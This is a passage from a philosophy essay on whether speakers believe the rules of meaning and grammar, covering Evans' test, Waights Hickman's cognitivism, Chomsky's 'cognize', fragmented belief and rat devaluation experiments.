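Evans, Davies and Wright tried to explain understanding without crediting speakers with beliefs about the axioms. Defenders of cognitivism about meaning think this leaves out speakers' reasons for choosing and interpreting words as they do. On their view, speakers really know what words mean and how they combine, and rely on this knowledge when they speak and understand. Waights Hickman, who defends this view, agrees with Evans that a belief must be able to serve many projects, and argues that knowledge of word meanings can.

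Opponents often grant that someone who understands "The dinner is ready" also knows what the sentence means, but they regard this knowledge as a by-product of understanding. Waights Hickman holds that it is part of understanding itself. Her claim is about what speakers know and can use as a reason, not about how the brain processes language. Johnson and Lepore use "cognitivism" differently, for the view that speakers have *tacit* knowledge of a grammar. Evans could accept that view in his own sense of "tacit".

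### Acting on facts

Waights Hickman's argument starts from the idea that people can act on a fact only if they know it. The philosopher John Hyman compares facts to a guide. A traveller who sees his guide turn left can follow him. If the traveller only hallucinates the guide turning left, he isn't following anyone, even if the guide did turn left.

Hornsby, who rejects cognitivism, supplied another example. Edmund asks his mother whether the ice on the pond is thick enough for skating. She thinks it is, but to trick him she says it is too thin. In fact it is too thin. Edmund stays off the ice because he believes her, but he does not know that the ice is too thin, so that fact does not guide him.

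Applied to language, the argument is:

1. A fact can be someone's reason for doing or thinking something only if they know it.
2. Speakers choose and interpret words for reasons, and these include facts about what words mean and how they combine.
3. So speakers know those facts. (From 1 and 2.)

In her doctoral thesis, *Practical Knowledge and Linguistic Competence*, Waights Hickman describes a case that creates a difficulty for premise 1. Anne learns what a word means from someone who is trying to mislead her but accidentally tells her the truth. She seems to understand the word perfectly well, but she is in the same position as Edmund, so by the standard applied to him she does not know what it means. Waights Hickman answers that knowledge of meaning is unusual, because what matters is whether it enables people to communicate, not how they got it.

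It would be simpler to say that speakers need only *believe* the facts about meaning, rather than know them. Heck (2006), in *Reason and Language*, says that belief is the relevant notion and that it does not matter whether the speaker has good grounds for it. Evans' test is about belief, so a cognitivist who makes this change concedes nothing to him.

A reason can guide people without their thinking of it. Someone walking to the post office relies on what they know about traffic and street names, though they may think only about where they are going. Mary, a chess player, will talk about strategy if asked why she moved her rook, but she will cite the rules if asked why she did not move it diagonally. One might object that the rules only made her move possible and gave her no reason for it. Waights Hickman replies that what counts as a reason depends on what we want explained. That seems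 right for Mary, but she can state the rules of chess, while most speakers cannot state the rules of their language.

### Children who play chess before they can talk

In his longer essay of 1986, Wright imagined small children who learn to play chess before they learn to speak. Some of them come to play well, and respond inventively to positions they have never seen. He found it hard to see how they could do this except by inference from premises that include the rules of the game. Waights Hickman, who quotes the passage, gives three grounds for saying that the children know the rules:

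- The rules make sense of what the children do.
- Without this knowledge, we could not explain how they cope with new positions.
- The children do not follow the rules mechanically. They object to illegal moves, and they correct play that breaks the rules.

The second ground is not enough by itself, because Wright's homing pigeon also copes with places it has never seen. The third better distinguishes the children from the pigeon. Like the player who can force checkmate with two bishops, the children can use their knowledge differently depending on what they want. A child who wants to annoy her little brother can slide her bishop straight down the board and wait for him to protest, even though she cannot say anything about the rule.

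The children are imaginary, but they show that implicit knowledge could pass Evans' test. A cognitivist needs to find something similar in how people use words.

### A surprise for Jane

Waights Hickman's main example is a conversation among four friends. David and Natalia speak Spanish and English, while Jane and Anne speak only English. David wants to buy Jane a present and says to Natalia in front of the others, "Let us meet at the market tomorrow and look for a regalo." *Regalo* is Spanish for "gift".

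David has several desires:

- He wants to meet Natalia so that they can buy Jane a gift.
- He wants the gift to be a surprise.
- He does not want to seem rude or make anyone suspicious.

He also has several beliefs:

- "Regalo" means gift.
- Natalia knows that it does.
- Jane and Anne do not, so they will not fully understand the sentence.
- Holding the whole conversation in Spanish would seem rude and suggest a secret.

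David's belief about the word explains his choice only together with his other beliefs. If we keep that belief fixed and change the others, as Evans' test requires, he will do something else.

| What changes | What David might do |
|---|---|
| He wants Jane to look forward to the gift | Say "gift" |
| He finds out that Jane has been learning Spanish | Wait and talk to Natalia alone |
| He wants to teach Jane the word | Say "regalo" and hold up a wrapped box |
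| Jane asks what a regalo is, and he wants to keep the secret | Tell her that it is a kind of melon |

This directly answers Wright's question about what desire has to do with it. David uses the word because he wants to keep a secret, and with different desires he would put the same information to other uses. His beliefs about whole sentences don't seem enough to explain what he does, since he has probably never heard this sentence before and he expects Jane to miss its point because of one word.

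The weakness of the example is that David can easily say what "regalo" means. Wright had already accepted that *explicit* knowledge of an axiom would serve many projects, so he could accept everything in the table. Waights Hickman doubts that speakers have much explicit knowledge of this kind, because people can use a word well without knowing how to explain it. She also gives examples within one language. A speaker may say "rebarbative" to impress people or "off-putting" to be understood, and might struggle to define either word. But the speaker can usually say that the two words mean much the same, which may be all that this choice requires.

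### A red apple and a bug

An example from Weiss, which Waights Hickman discusses, depends less on definitions. A speaker says "The apple is red" to explain the word "red" to a learner. For the explanation to work, the learner must be able to tell what the speaker is saying about the apple. If everything in view were either a red disc or a blue square, the learner could not tell whether "red" meant red or round, however many red things the speaker pointed out. To see that the discs and squares are not enough to teach the word, the speaker needs a belief about what "red" means, and knowing what "The apple is red" means does not seem to be enough.

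The choice here also depends on desire. A practical joker who wants the learner to think that "red" means round would choose the discs, for the same reason that a good teacher would avoid them. Neither needs to be able to define "red".

However, the teacher is talking about a word, and Waights Hickman thinks this limits what the example can show. People who talk about words use what they know about words, just as people who talk about cats use what they know about cats. It doesn't follow that someone who says that the cat is in the doorway uses any knowledge of the word "cat".

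She therefore turns to a conversation that is not about language. Anne says "There's a bug in the room", and Jane cannot tell whether Anne means an insect or a hidden microphone, so she asks. Her question makes sense only if she realises that the meaning of the sentence depends on the meaning of "bug". Once Anne answers, Jane has a reason to interpret the whole sentence one way.

The role of desire is less clear in this example. If Jane had planted a microphone herself, she might pretend to think that Anne meant an insect, and open a window. But she would already have understood the sentence both ways, and her wish to avoid discovery would affect only what she did next. Waights Hickman accepts that a mechanism outside the speaker's reasoning might supply the two interpretations. Jane's question is good evidence that she has a belief about "bug", but we can learn little from it about how she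 understood the rest of the sentence.

### Hornsby on fluent speech

Most conversation doesn't involve secrets, lessons or misunderstandings. In a symposium with Stanley, *Semantic Knowledge and Practical Knowledge* (2005), Hornsby argued that people do not use knowledge about words at all in ordinary speech. She claimed that the knowledge they exercise when they speak is practical. Speakers simply voice their thoughts, and hearers hear the meaning in the words. On her view, a woman who tells a friend that the train is late intentionally *says* that the train is late, but she need not intentionally utter those particular words as a means of saying it. Facts about the words therefore need not be among her reasons.

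Heck imagined creatures who really are like this. One of them decides to tell his wife that he loves her, and his mouth makes a sound he is not aware of. She does not consciously hear it, but she recognises what he has told her. To the couple it seems like telepathy.

People are aware of the words they use, and know that the wrong word can stop them from saying what they mean. Someone who thinks that "livid" means flushed may say "Jones was livid" and fail to say that Jones was flushed. Heck concludes that people say things *by* uttering sentences, and must have conscious beliefs about what the sentences mean to do so. This is a good reply to Hornsby, but it supports only half of cognitivism. Heck deliberately leaves aside how the meanings of sentences depend on their parts, and Wright agreed that speakers know what whole sentences mean.

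Stanley (2005), the other contributor to the symposium, argues in *Hornsby on the Phenomenology of Speech* that speakers choose individual words for reasons even when they talk quickly. A speaker can say "the man in the brown hat" only if the listener can be expected to know which man is meant. Otherwise, the speaker has to say "a man in a brown hat". In a jewellery shop, a speaker can ask Frank "Which are you thinking of purchasing?" only if he believes that Frank is looking at a set of necklaces. Speakers make these choices in no noticeable time, but that doesn't show that they lack the relevant knowledge, since we still take people who swerve quickly around a pothole to know about the pothole.

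Stanley also quotes P. F. Strawson's remark that speakers may choose "a" when they want to hide someone's identity. A man who does not want his wife to know whom he met may say that he had lunch with "a colleague", though "the colleague I told you about" would be just as true. He uses the difference between "a" and "the" for a purpose, yet few native speakers can explain it to a learner, so the articles are better evidence for *implicit* knowledge than "regalo" is. Evans could reply that the difference affects when each word is appropriate, not when the sentence is true, so knowing it is not knowing an axiom. That may be right about some uses of the articles, but it is hard to believe that speakers can reason about when to use "the" without having any beliefs about what it contributes to a sentence.

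Waights Hickman's own reply to Hornsby is that fluency hides what people rely on. Mary does not think about how rooks move while planning an attack in chess, but she could not plan it without that knowledge. When a student uses "refute" to mean "deny", we can see that communication has failed because the student does not know what the word means. Waights Hickman infers that such knowledge is also needed when communication goes well.

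The inference is not quite safe, because people might use their beliefs about words only when something goes wrong, while fluent speech depends on the isolated states that Evans described. Similarly, a person crossing an icy pavement thinks about where to put each foot, but that doesn't show that every step on dry ground depends on beliefs about feet. The beliefs about words would still pass Evans' test, which requires only that a belief *could* serve many projects. But linguistic competence would not consist in those beliefs, contrary to what cognitivists claim.

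The effects of correction are some evidence against such a sharp division. Once a teacher has explained what "refute" means, a student can choose the word more carefully in an essay. With a little practice, the student will presumably also use it correctly in conversation and understand it when others use it. The belief acquired from the teacher has then changed whatever fluent speech depends on. It may have done so by gradually training a separate state, so the case is not decisive. Still, it would be surprising if a state that people can correct in this way were as isolated as Evans thought.

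### Words and rules of combination

The examples so far have mostly been about single words, but cognitivists also say that speakers know how words combine. Gross's example is the rule that a sentence made of a noun phrase and a verb phrase is true if and only if there is something to which both phrases apply. "Jill runs" is therefore true if and only if something is Jill and runs. Speakers do not offer this rule as a reason for saying anything.

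Waights Hickman's best evidence about combination is the sentence "John saw the man with binoculars". None of its words needs to change its meaning for the sentence to have two interpretations:

- If "with binoculars" combines with "the man", the man had the binoculars.
- If it combines with "saw the man", John used them to see him.

Speakers can notice the ambiguity, trace it to these two ways of grouping the words, and use it. Someone who wants to be clear may pause after "man" to suggest that John had the binoculars, and a comedian who wants both meanings will avoid the pause. Waights Hickman takes this to show that speakers respond to rules they could not state.

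But another possible explanation is that the speaker silently tries out the sentence with and without a pause, notices what each version seems to mean, and chooses the one they want. They would then need beliefs about what each whole sentence means, but the rules that produced those meanings could remain as isolated as Evans said.

The same explanation works for a subtler example from Stanley. "John owns a donkey" and "John is a donkey-owner" express the same thought. A speaker who wants to add "Mary beats it" will choose the first, because "it" can refer back to "a donkey" but not to the "donkey" in "donkey-owner". Hardly anyone could state the rule behind this, and the choice depends on what the speaker wants to say next. But perhaps the speaker simply finds that "John is a donkey-owner. Mary beats it" sounds wrong.

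David could not have worked out that Jane would miss the point just by trying out the sentence on himself, because he understands "regalo". He needed a belief about the word and about who knows it. To make an equally good case for rules, a cognitivist needs an example of a speaker who takes account of a *listener's* ignorance of a rule.

Waights Hickman mentions in passing that people simplify their grammar for children, and this can be developed into such a case. Suppose a toddler takes "The dog was chased by the cat" to mean that the dog did the chasing. Her father could say "The cat chased the dog" instead. He could also use the harder construction to tell her older sister something that the toddler would not understand. To predict the toddler's mistake, he needs to believe something about how word order affects meaning in sentences of this kind. That belief plays the same role in his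 plans as the belief about "regalo" plays in David's.

Even so, the father's belief is about one construction, and he could probably put it into words. It is much less general than the rule about noun phrases and verb phrases, which applies to almost every sentence he says. The examples therefore make a good case that speakers have beliefs about many word meanings and perhaps about some constructions, but a weak case that they believe the most general rules. Waights Hickman admits that she cannot prove from examples that *all* facts about meaning are available to reason, and allows that some of what speakers know may be only tacit. This concession is reasonable but large, because the general rules let a speaker with a finite vocabulary understand endlessly many sentences.

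### The limits that cognitivists concede

Waights Hickman agrees with Evans that implicit knowledge of meaning is useful only for using and understanding language. She thinks its content and its implicitness together explain this, just as they would explain why implicit knowledge of chess is useful only for chess. Within conversation, she sees no limit to the beliefs and desires that knowledge of meaning can combine with, since a speaker may consider anything about the listener or the situation when choosing how to say something.

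She also concedes that speakers cannot use such knowledge to assess a theory of their own language, as in Stich's example about Chomsky. In Johnson and Lepore's version, a wealthy theorist promises you a million dollars if a certain rule *R* holds in your language. You have stored *R*, but you do not conclude that you will get the money.

Waights Hickman replies that people can know *R* without knowing that *R is a rule of their language*, and that only the second piece of knowledge would lead them to the conclusion about the money. She compares this to the case of a man who unconsciously believes that women are oversensitive. When his analyst tells him that he has this belief, he accepts that the analyst is right if he does have it, but he does not conclude that the analyst is right, because he is unaware of the belief.

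The comparison shows that a real belief can fail to produce a conclusion about itself. But the man's belief can still lead him to conclusions about women, for example that a female colleague's complaint is exaggerated. To compare the two cases fairly, we should ask whether *R* can also lead to conclusions about its own subject matter. The distinction between knowing *R* and knowing that *R* holds in the language also helps less with axioms of a theory of meaning, because these are already statements about the language.

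Suppose the theorist offers David a million dollars if "regalo" means gift in Spanish. If David trusts the theorist, he will start planning how to spend it. If the offer instead depends on whether Gross' rule about noun phrases and verb phrases holds in English, most speakers will have to ask a linguist whether they get the money.

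## The case against the test as a condition on belief

Waights Hickman accepts Evans' test and argues that many of a speaker's beliefs about words pass it. Other critics reject the test or think it unimportant. If a state can be a belief without serving many projects, premise 1 of Evans' argument is false, and speakers might believe the axioms no matter how isolated the states that store them are.

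### Chomsky's "cognize"

Chomsky thought that a science of language need not respect the ordinary concept of belief, and he did not argue that stored rules of grammar pass a test for belief. In *Rules and representations* (1980), he hoped to bring the study of human intelligence into the natural sciences by treating the structures of the mind as "mental organs". In remarks on chomsky.info, he also calls the circulatory system an organ, while admitting that this is not the usual sense of the word. Scientists often extend the meanings of everyday words in this way, and nobody objects if the result is a good theory.

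Chomsky said that speakers "cognize" their grammar. They cognize the facts about sentences that they know in the ordinary sense, the rules from which those facts follow, and the innate principles that helped them learn the rules. Cognizing is like knowing, except that a person may never be able to become conscious of what they cognize. A review of the book in The New York Review of Books explained that even an infant who has not begun to speak cognizes grammar, in the sense of having mental modules that experience can trigger later. The infant cognizes grammar in this sense whether its states serve one project or many.

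In 1980, *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* printed parts of Chomsky's book with comments by other researchers. One of the comments, "What every speaker cognizes", was by Stich, who had already argued that psychologists should distinguish beliefs from the states that only help to cause them. "Cognize" covers both. An English speaker cognizes that "John likes himself" is acceptable, and also cognizes the principle of grammar that makes it acceptable. The speaker can tell a learner that the sentence is acceptable, but usually can't tell the learner the principle. Anyone who wants to explain this difference still has to distinguish beliefs from the states that only help to cause them, whatever they call the two.

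Chomsky could agree and say that explaining conversations is not the linguist's job. But even if linguists can ignore the concept of belief, the concept may still mark a real difference. Rattan (2002), in *Tacit knowledge of grammar*, argues that Stich's and Evans' conditions, together with one about self-knowledge, all reflect the connection between belief and rationality, and that they separate two kinds of psychological explanation. Gross draws a similar distinction for meaning. We may credit speakers with knowledge to make sense of what they do, or because an empirical theory of language requires it, and the knowledge seems to differ in the two cases, both in content and in its role in the mind.

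In 1986 Chomsky still wrote of speakers as knowing rules, but he later stopped. Collins (2022), in *Chomsky, Cognizing, and Tacit Knowledge*, argues that "knowledge of language" always had only a thin sense in generative linguistics. On his reading, linguists use the phrase to refer to what they want to explain, and it leaves open what sort of state explains it. Barrios, in *Knowledge of Grammar and Concept Possession*, quotes a different reading from Fodor, who attributes to Chomsky the view that children have innate beliefs about language and work out their consequences. If Collins is right, Chomsky and Evans hardly disagree, since Chomsky's theory doesn't need the claim that the stored information is a belief.

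### Whether many uses come from being explicit

Knowles and Weiss object more directly, suggesting that a state can serve many projects because it is explicit, not because it is a belief. Someone who can put a piece of information into words can tell it to a friend, write it down, or use it as a premise in a conscious argument. An implicit belief would have fewer uses. So if the state that stores an axiom has only one use, the reason may be that the speaker cannot express the axiom, which we already knew, rather than that the speaker does not believe it.

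If this is right, implicit states in general should have few uses. According to Waights Hickman, Rattan replied to Knowles that some implicit states have many uses. Rattan's example is a man who believes that women are oversensitive and draws other conclusions from this belief, though he is unaware that he holds it.

Barrios describes better evidence from children. Preschool children cannot explain the difference between animate and inanimate things, but they use it in many ways. They can judge what grows, heals, falls ill and dies. Four-year-olds told one researcher that "The chair is asleep" was silly. Children also pretend that a doll is alive while knowing that it is not. In an experiment by Opfer and Siegler, preschoolers who did not know that plants move learned that plants can move towards goals. They immediately inferred that plants are alive, and drew further conclusions from that.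 So the children formed new beliefs by combining what they had just been told with information they could not put into words.

Barrios also mentions Newton and Leibniz, who could not define the limit of a series but could say what the limit of a particular series was. They used the idea in other fields too, Newton in physics and Leibniz in metaphysics.

Knowles could answer that grammar is much harder to bring to consciousness than these examples. He calls it inaccessible "in a rather deep way", whereas a psychoanalyst might help the man to recognise his belief, and later mathematicians did define limits. But this would only explain why stored grammar fails Evans' test, without showing that we should excuse the failure.

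Some explanations do excuse a failure. A paralysed person who does not answer a question may still have the relevant belief, because the same belief would lead them to answer if the paralysis went away. To excuse stored grammar in the same way, Knowles would need a reason to think that the state would have other uses if the speaker could become conscious of it, and nobody has produced one. A speaker who studies linguistics does come to use the rules in new ways, but Stich's example of the linguist suggests that this is because the speaker has acquired a second state, an ordinary belief.

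### Beliefs that guide one activity and not another

People often fail to use their beliefs, even explicit ones. In *Fragmented Models of Belief*, Egan argues that philosophers should stop representing all of a person's beliefs with a single object, such as a function that assigns a probability to every proposition. In such a model, the same beliefs explain everything the person does for a reason, as if all their beliefs were "always on".

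In one of his examples, a woman called Lucille is asked the name of the youngest von Trapp child in *The Sound of Music*. She hesitates and says that she doesn't know. But if asked whether the name was Gretl, she says "Yes, of course." Both questions require the same information, yet no single probability explains both answers, because if Lucille was confident all along that the name was Gretl, we cannot explain her answer to the first question, and if she was not, we cannot explain her answer to the second.

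In another example, a friend of Egan's was watching a film when a thunderstorm cut off the power. The friend decided to check their email instead and went upstairs to turn on the computer. They knew that computers need electricity, and would have said so if asked, but this knowledge did not guide their decision to go upstairs.

David Lewis described a longer-lasting case of his own. He once believed that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east–west, that the railway nearby ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel, where "roughly" meant to within 20 degrees. If the first two beliefs were true, the street and the railway would differ in direction by at least 50 degrees (90 − 20 − 20), so the third would be false. Drayson, in *The fragmented mind*, quotes Lewis's explanation that his beliefs were in overlapping fragments, and that "the whole system of beliefs never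 manifested itself all at once".

If beliefs can be compartmentalised like this, a state that guides one activity and not another may still be a belief, and an axiom might be a belief in a very small compartment.

However, each of these beliefs still has many uses within its compartment. While Lewis was on Nassau Street, he could have used his belief about its direction to find someone's house, to plant a garden that gets the afternoon sun, or to send a tourist the wrong way. These beliefs can also easily become available outside their compartments. The friend realised the mistake as soon as the computer failed to start, and once someone has said "Gretl", Lucille can use the name to win a quiz or correct a child. We know of no reminder that would make the state behind a rule of grammar available in this way.

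Waights Hickman gives an example of a more lasting barrier. A woman called Smith believes two mathematical propositions but can never see how one bears on the other, however much her teacher helps. Each of these beliefs can presumably still combine with many of her other beliefs, and Evans' test does not require a belief to combine with *every* other belief.

Drayson describes a bolder way to defend limited beliefs: say that people believe things only *for certain purposes*. Suppose someone knows that a scene is lit from below but suffers an optical illusion because their visual system assumes that light comes from above. We could say that they believe for the purposes of vision that the light comes from above, and for more general purposes that it comes from below. We could likewise say that Ruth believes, for the purpose of understanding sentences, that "a" refers to John. That belief would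 serve only one project, so premise 1 would be false.

But this method works for almost anything. By this method, the viewers of Julesz' dots would believe, for the purpose of seeing depth, that one dot was very slightly nearer the nose than another. Egan's own examples are more demanding, because they involve actions that people take for reasons. He points out that the friend's trip upstairs was something we want to explain by what the friend believed and wanted, not a reflex or an automatic routine. The visual system uses its assumption about light in the same way whatever the person wants. If we called the assumption a belief anyway, as Harman would, we would need another word for states whose effects do depend on what the person wants.

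Someone might accept that. Davies concluded that isolation is not quite decisive against belief, which seems right. Lucille's lapse lasts a moment, Lewis' confusion lasted longer, and Smith's will last all her life, so there is no obvious point at which a compartment becomes too small to hold a belief.

### How many projects are enough

Evans required "many distinct projects" but gave no number, which is partly why Campbell could offer the plot of *Bleak House* as a counterexample. It would be arbitrary to count a state as a belief if it has ten uses but not if it has nine.

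Schwitzgebel, in *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, argues that no good theory of belief will draw a sharp line between believing and not believing. He starts from Gilbert Ryle's account, on which a person who believes that ice is dangerously thin tends to skate warily, warn other skaters, shudder, object when someone says the ice is safe, and draw conclusions from its being thin. Someone who has only some of these tendencies may have an excuse for lacking the others. For example, a skater may give no warning because he would enjoy watching the others fall in. But if we accepted every excuse, we could ascribe any belief to anyone, so some people must have part of the pattern and no excuse for lacking the rest. Schwitzgebel thinks there is also no sharp line if beliefs are representations stored in the mind, because a representation counts as a belief only if the mind uses it in the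 right ways, and the mind may use it in only some of them.

Schwitzgebel's main example is Juliet, a white philosophy professor who has studied the evidence and sincerely argues that all races are equally intelligent. Yet black students never look bright to her on the first day of term, and she is more surprised when a black student writes an excellent essay than when another student does. Schwitzgebel says it is not quite right to say either that Juliet believes the races are equally intelligent or that she doesn't. He compares her to a computer that is stable except just after it has printed something. Whether we call it stable depends on whether we want to play games on it or print a dissertation, and a careful description would just say when it crashes.

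This is different from being unsure. Juliet has no doubts when she thinks about the question, so it would be misleading to say that she is 60 per cent confident. We also could not predict from that number that she will win the debate and mark the essays unfairly.

Other philosophers insist on a definite answer. Tamar Gendler thinks that Juliet believes what she sincerely judges, and that a more primitive state, an "alief", produces her other reactions. *Believe It or Not* (Thompson 2016) doubts that we need a new kind of state, because the existing kinds differ in how well they combine with other states. Thompson ranks considered judgements as combining best, followed by explicit beliefs and then implicit ones.

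If belief comes in degrees, Evans' premise 1 cannot be a strict cut-off, and his argument shows at most that the state behind an axiom is a long way from being a clear case of belief. That is still a substantial conclusion. Height also comes in degrees, and a man of five feet is clearly not tall, even though a man of five foot eleven may be a borderline case. David's belief that "regalo" means gift is close to the top of the scale, and the rule that combines noun phrases with verb phrases is close to the bottom. A native speaker's grasp of the difference between "a" and "the" may be somewhere in between.

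Agreeing on how many projects a belief must serve would not help either, because it is more informative to say *which* uses a state has than how many. Juliet's egalitarian opinion, for example, has plenty of uses, but nearly all of them are in argument and deliberate judgement.

### Davies' criterion: having the concepts

Davies preferred instead to separate beliefs from states such as stored grammar by requiring that a believer have the concepts that make up the belief. A child can see depth because their visual system registers the disparity between two retinal images, even if the child lacks the concept of a retina. Philosophers call the content of such a state *nonconceptual*, meaning that a person can be in the state without having the concepts we use to describe it.

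This criterion deals well with compartments. Lucille has all the concepts she needs to think that the youngest child's name was Gretl, so she can go on believing it even when she cannot recall it.

It also gives a simple argument about grammar. Barrios applies it to a principle from an older version of Chomsky's theory, which says that an anaphor, such as "himself", must be bound in its local domain. Roughly, a suitable phrase nearby must refer to the same person and *c-command* the anaphor. One phrase c-commands another, again roughly, if every larger phrase containing the first also contains the second.

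In "John likes himself", the name "John" c-commands "himself", and the sentence is fine. In "John's mother likes himself", "John" is inside the phrase "John's mother", which does not contain "himself", so "John" does not c-command it. The whole phrase "John's mother" does, but it has the wrong gender. English speakers duly reject the sentence. Barrios argues that they do not believe the principle:

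1. To believe a proposition, a person must have the concepts that make it up.
2. The principle about anaphors involves the concept of c-command.
3. Ordinary speakers do not have the concept of c-command.
4. So ordinary speakers do not believe the principle. (From 1, 2 and 3.)

Premise 3 is very plausible. Young children are competent speakers, and people with Williams syndrome, who typically score between 50 and 70 on full IQ tests, can judge accurately whether sentences obey the principle. But James Higginbotham denied the premise. He held that ordinary speakers do have the concept, though not consciously.

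Waights Hickman suggests another reply for cognitivists, who claim that speakers know the facts a theory describes, not that speakers think of those facts as the theorist does. Speakers may therefore believe the principle about "himself" in simpler terms of their own. This is plausible for the meaning of "red", which a theorist might describe as a complicated mathematical function, but less plausible for c-command, because nobody has said what the simpler terms would be.

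### Whether the criterion can stand alone

To decide between Barrios and Higginbotham, we need a way to tell whether a person has a concept. Evans' Generality Constraint (1982) looks like the obvious choice. Under this constraint, anyone who can think that *a* is *F* and that *b* is *G* can also think that *a* is *G*. So a speaker who has the concept of c-command should be able to think, of any two phrases, that the first c-commands the second.

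Barrios points out that this does not settle anything. Higginbotham will say that speakers can think such thoughts unconsciously, and his opponents will deny it. Finding out whether someone can have a thought about c-command is no easier than finding out whether they have the concept.

Looking for states that recombine is not enough either. The visual system can register many disparities at many points on the retina. If it can register one disparity here and another there, it can presumably register them the other way round. Such recombination fits the pattern the Generality Constraint describes, but it does not give the viewer a concept of disparity. The recombination has to take place in the person's own thinking, and we need some evidence of when it does.

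Barrios answers that a concept must "cross domains", meaning that a person can apply it directly to many different subjects and tasks. An engineer called Mary uses the concept of a parabola to work out the path of a projectile, design an antenna, teach her son geometry and describe the rise and fall of a historical figure. Research has found that good baseball fielders run so that the tangent of the angle at which they look up at the ball increases at a constant rate. But they use this information only to catch balls, and it does not help them with trigonometry.

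Susan Dwyer and Paul Pietroski give an example in which knowledge of grammar seems to guide something other than language use. A man called Bloggs notices that ten dollars are in the left-hand box whenever an experimenter says something grammatical, and in the right-hand box otherwise. The experimenter says "John and Bill think that Mary wants pictures of each other." Bloggs hears that something is wrong with the sentence and chooses the right-hand box. According to Dwyer and Pietroski, he relied on an unconscious belief about anaphors to find the money.

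Barrios replies with a similar case, in which a man called Ploggs finds the money by telling circles from squares. His visual system may detect the edges of a square by a mathematical procedure that he has never heard of. If Bloggs believes the principle about anaphors, it seems that Ploggs must also have beliefs about this procedure, which is absurd. It is better to say that Ploggs reasons from the belief that he can see a square, and Bloggs from the belief that the sentence is wrong. The processes that produced those beliefs affected the choice of box only indirectly.

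Domain crossing is very close to Evans' test. Both depend on whether a person can use the same information for many different things, and both discount indirect uses. So although Davies may be right that beliefs combine freely *because* they are made of concepts, we still have to look at which states combine with which to find out whether someone has the concepts.

Davies could try to avoid this by comparing a linguist with the same person as a child. The linguist has the concept of c-command and also stores the principle about anaphors. Davies could say that the stored state is not a belief because the linguist was already in it as a child, before acquiring the concept. This is a good reason to deny that the state requires the concept. But it assumes that the child lacked the concept, and if Higginbotham disagrees, we can only point out that the child never used it for anything except language.

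Davies' criterion does not need all of Evans' test, however. The imaginary being that watches the sky and reasons about the weather, but never wants anything, can freely combine its thoughts about clouds, rain and wind. It has the concepts, so by Davies' criterion it can have beliefs, even though they serve no projects. To apply the criterion, we need evidence that a state combines with others in the subject's thinking. In people and animals, most of that evidence comes from what they do to get what they want, but the criterion does not require desire.

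## Whether real rats behave like Evans' rat

Evans assumed that when a food has made a rat sick, the rat's information about the food has no effect except to make the rat avoid it. Psychologists began testing what real rats do with such information at about the time he published his argument.

### Pressing a lever for a food that caused illness

In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, Adams and Dickinson (1981) trained hungry rats to press a lever for one food and also gave them a second food that did not depend on pressing. One group then acquired an aversion to the food from the lever, and a control group acquired an aversion to the other food. When the rats next had access to the lever, pressing it produced no food, and the first group pressed less than the control group. The result was the same when the two foods alternated within each session instead of being given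 on separate days. Psychologists call this procedure outcome devaluation.

A later test confirmed that the two groups' aversions were about equally strong, so a general effect of illness cannot explain the difference. The rats also could not have learned during the test that pressing the lever now produced something unpleasant, because pressing it produced nothing. They apparently combined what they had learned about the lever with what they had learned about the food.

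These rats did more than Evans' rat, which only has to react to the look or smell of a food. But they did not have a second project, because eating less of a food and working less for it both help a rat avoid distress, the one desire that Wright allowed it.

### Tasting the food again

Bernard Balleine and Anthony Dickinson later asked what a rat learns from the illness. Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005) describe two possibilities in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*. The rat may learn that sucrose is followed by illness, which is close to believing that sucrose is poisonous. Or the illness may change how the rat will react to sucrose, which the rat discovers only when it next tastes some.

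To find out which was right, Balleine and Dickinson let thirsty rats press a lever for sucrose in a single session and then made them ill. If the rats had learned that sucrose brings illness, they should have pressed less the next time they had the chance. In several experiments, only the rats that had tasted sucrose again in the meantime pressed less. A person who learns that a food is poisonous stops buying it without having to taste it again. So as far as lever pressing goes, Evans seems to have been right that the rat does not believe the food is poisonous.

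However, the same rats went to the food tray less often even if they had not tasted the sucrose again. Robert Rescorla also found that a single illness could reduce lever pressing and chain pulling without another taste. Balleine and colleagues suspected that the difference depended on how close an action came to the food. In their earlier experiments, the rats had to press the lever and then push open a panel to reach the food, whereas Rescorla's rats had no panel to push.

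To test this, they trained 16 thirsty rats to press a lever and pull a chain, half in one order and half in the other. After one session with sucrose as the reward, they gave eight rats an injection that made them ill. They gave the other eight the same injection six hours later, too late to put them off the sucrose. The next day, with no sucrose available, the first eight performed the second action less often than the others, but the first action just as often.

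In another experiment, the researchers made 16 rats ill right after the sucrose session, then gave half of them sucrose to drink and the other half water. The rats that drank sucrose performed the first action less often than those that drank water, but both groups performed the second action about equally often. The groups were small, but the results fit the earlier ones and explain why Rescorla's differed.

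The rats usually performed the second action within a second or two of the first, but the illness immediately affected only the second. The rats had to taste sucrose before what they had learned affected the first action, much as Lucille had to hear the name "Gretl".

### When pressing becomes a habit

After long training, rats often stop adjusting how hard they work for a food when its value changes. In *Stimulus control of habits*, rats that had been ill after eating sucrose pellets ate fewer of them, but while pressing a lever produced no pellets, they pressed it as much as rats that had not been ill. Once pressing produced pellets again, they pressed less than the other rats. These rats are the most like Evans' rat, because their aversion affected how much they ate of the food in front of them but not how hard they worked for it when none came.

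Dickinson argued that what matters is whether a rat still experiences a connection between how much it presses and how much food it gets, rather than how much training it has had. A well-trained rat presses so steadily that it no longer experiences this connection. This may explain why rats in *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats* still pressed less for alcohol after drinking some beforehand, despite at least 100 training sessions. About one press in three produced alcohol, so pressing more would still have brought more.

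The effect of training length is not simple either. Iguchi (2017), in *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning*, trained groups of 10 or 11 rats for 2, 8 or 16 days, then let them eat their fill of the food they had been working for before testing them. Only the eight-day group pressed less as a result. In people, several attempts to show that longer training makes responses more habitual have failed, and *The evaluation of devaluation* suggests that some responses look habitual because the procedure did not make people want the reward any less.

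Even a rat that really is acting out of habit may still have its information about what the lever does. A person who has driven the same way to work for years may set off in that direction on a day off, though they know where the road goes. The habit shows only that the information isn't controlling that action at the moment.

### A lever that signals salt

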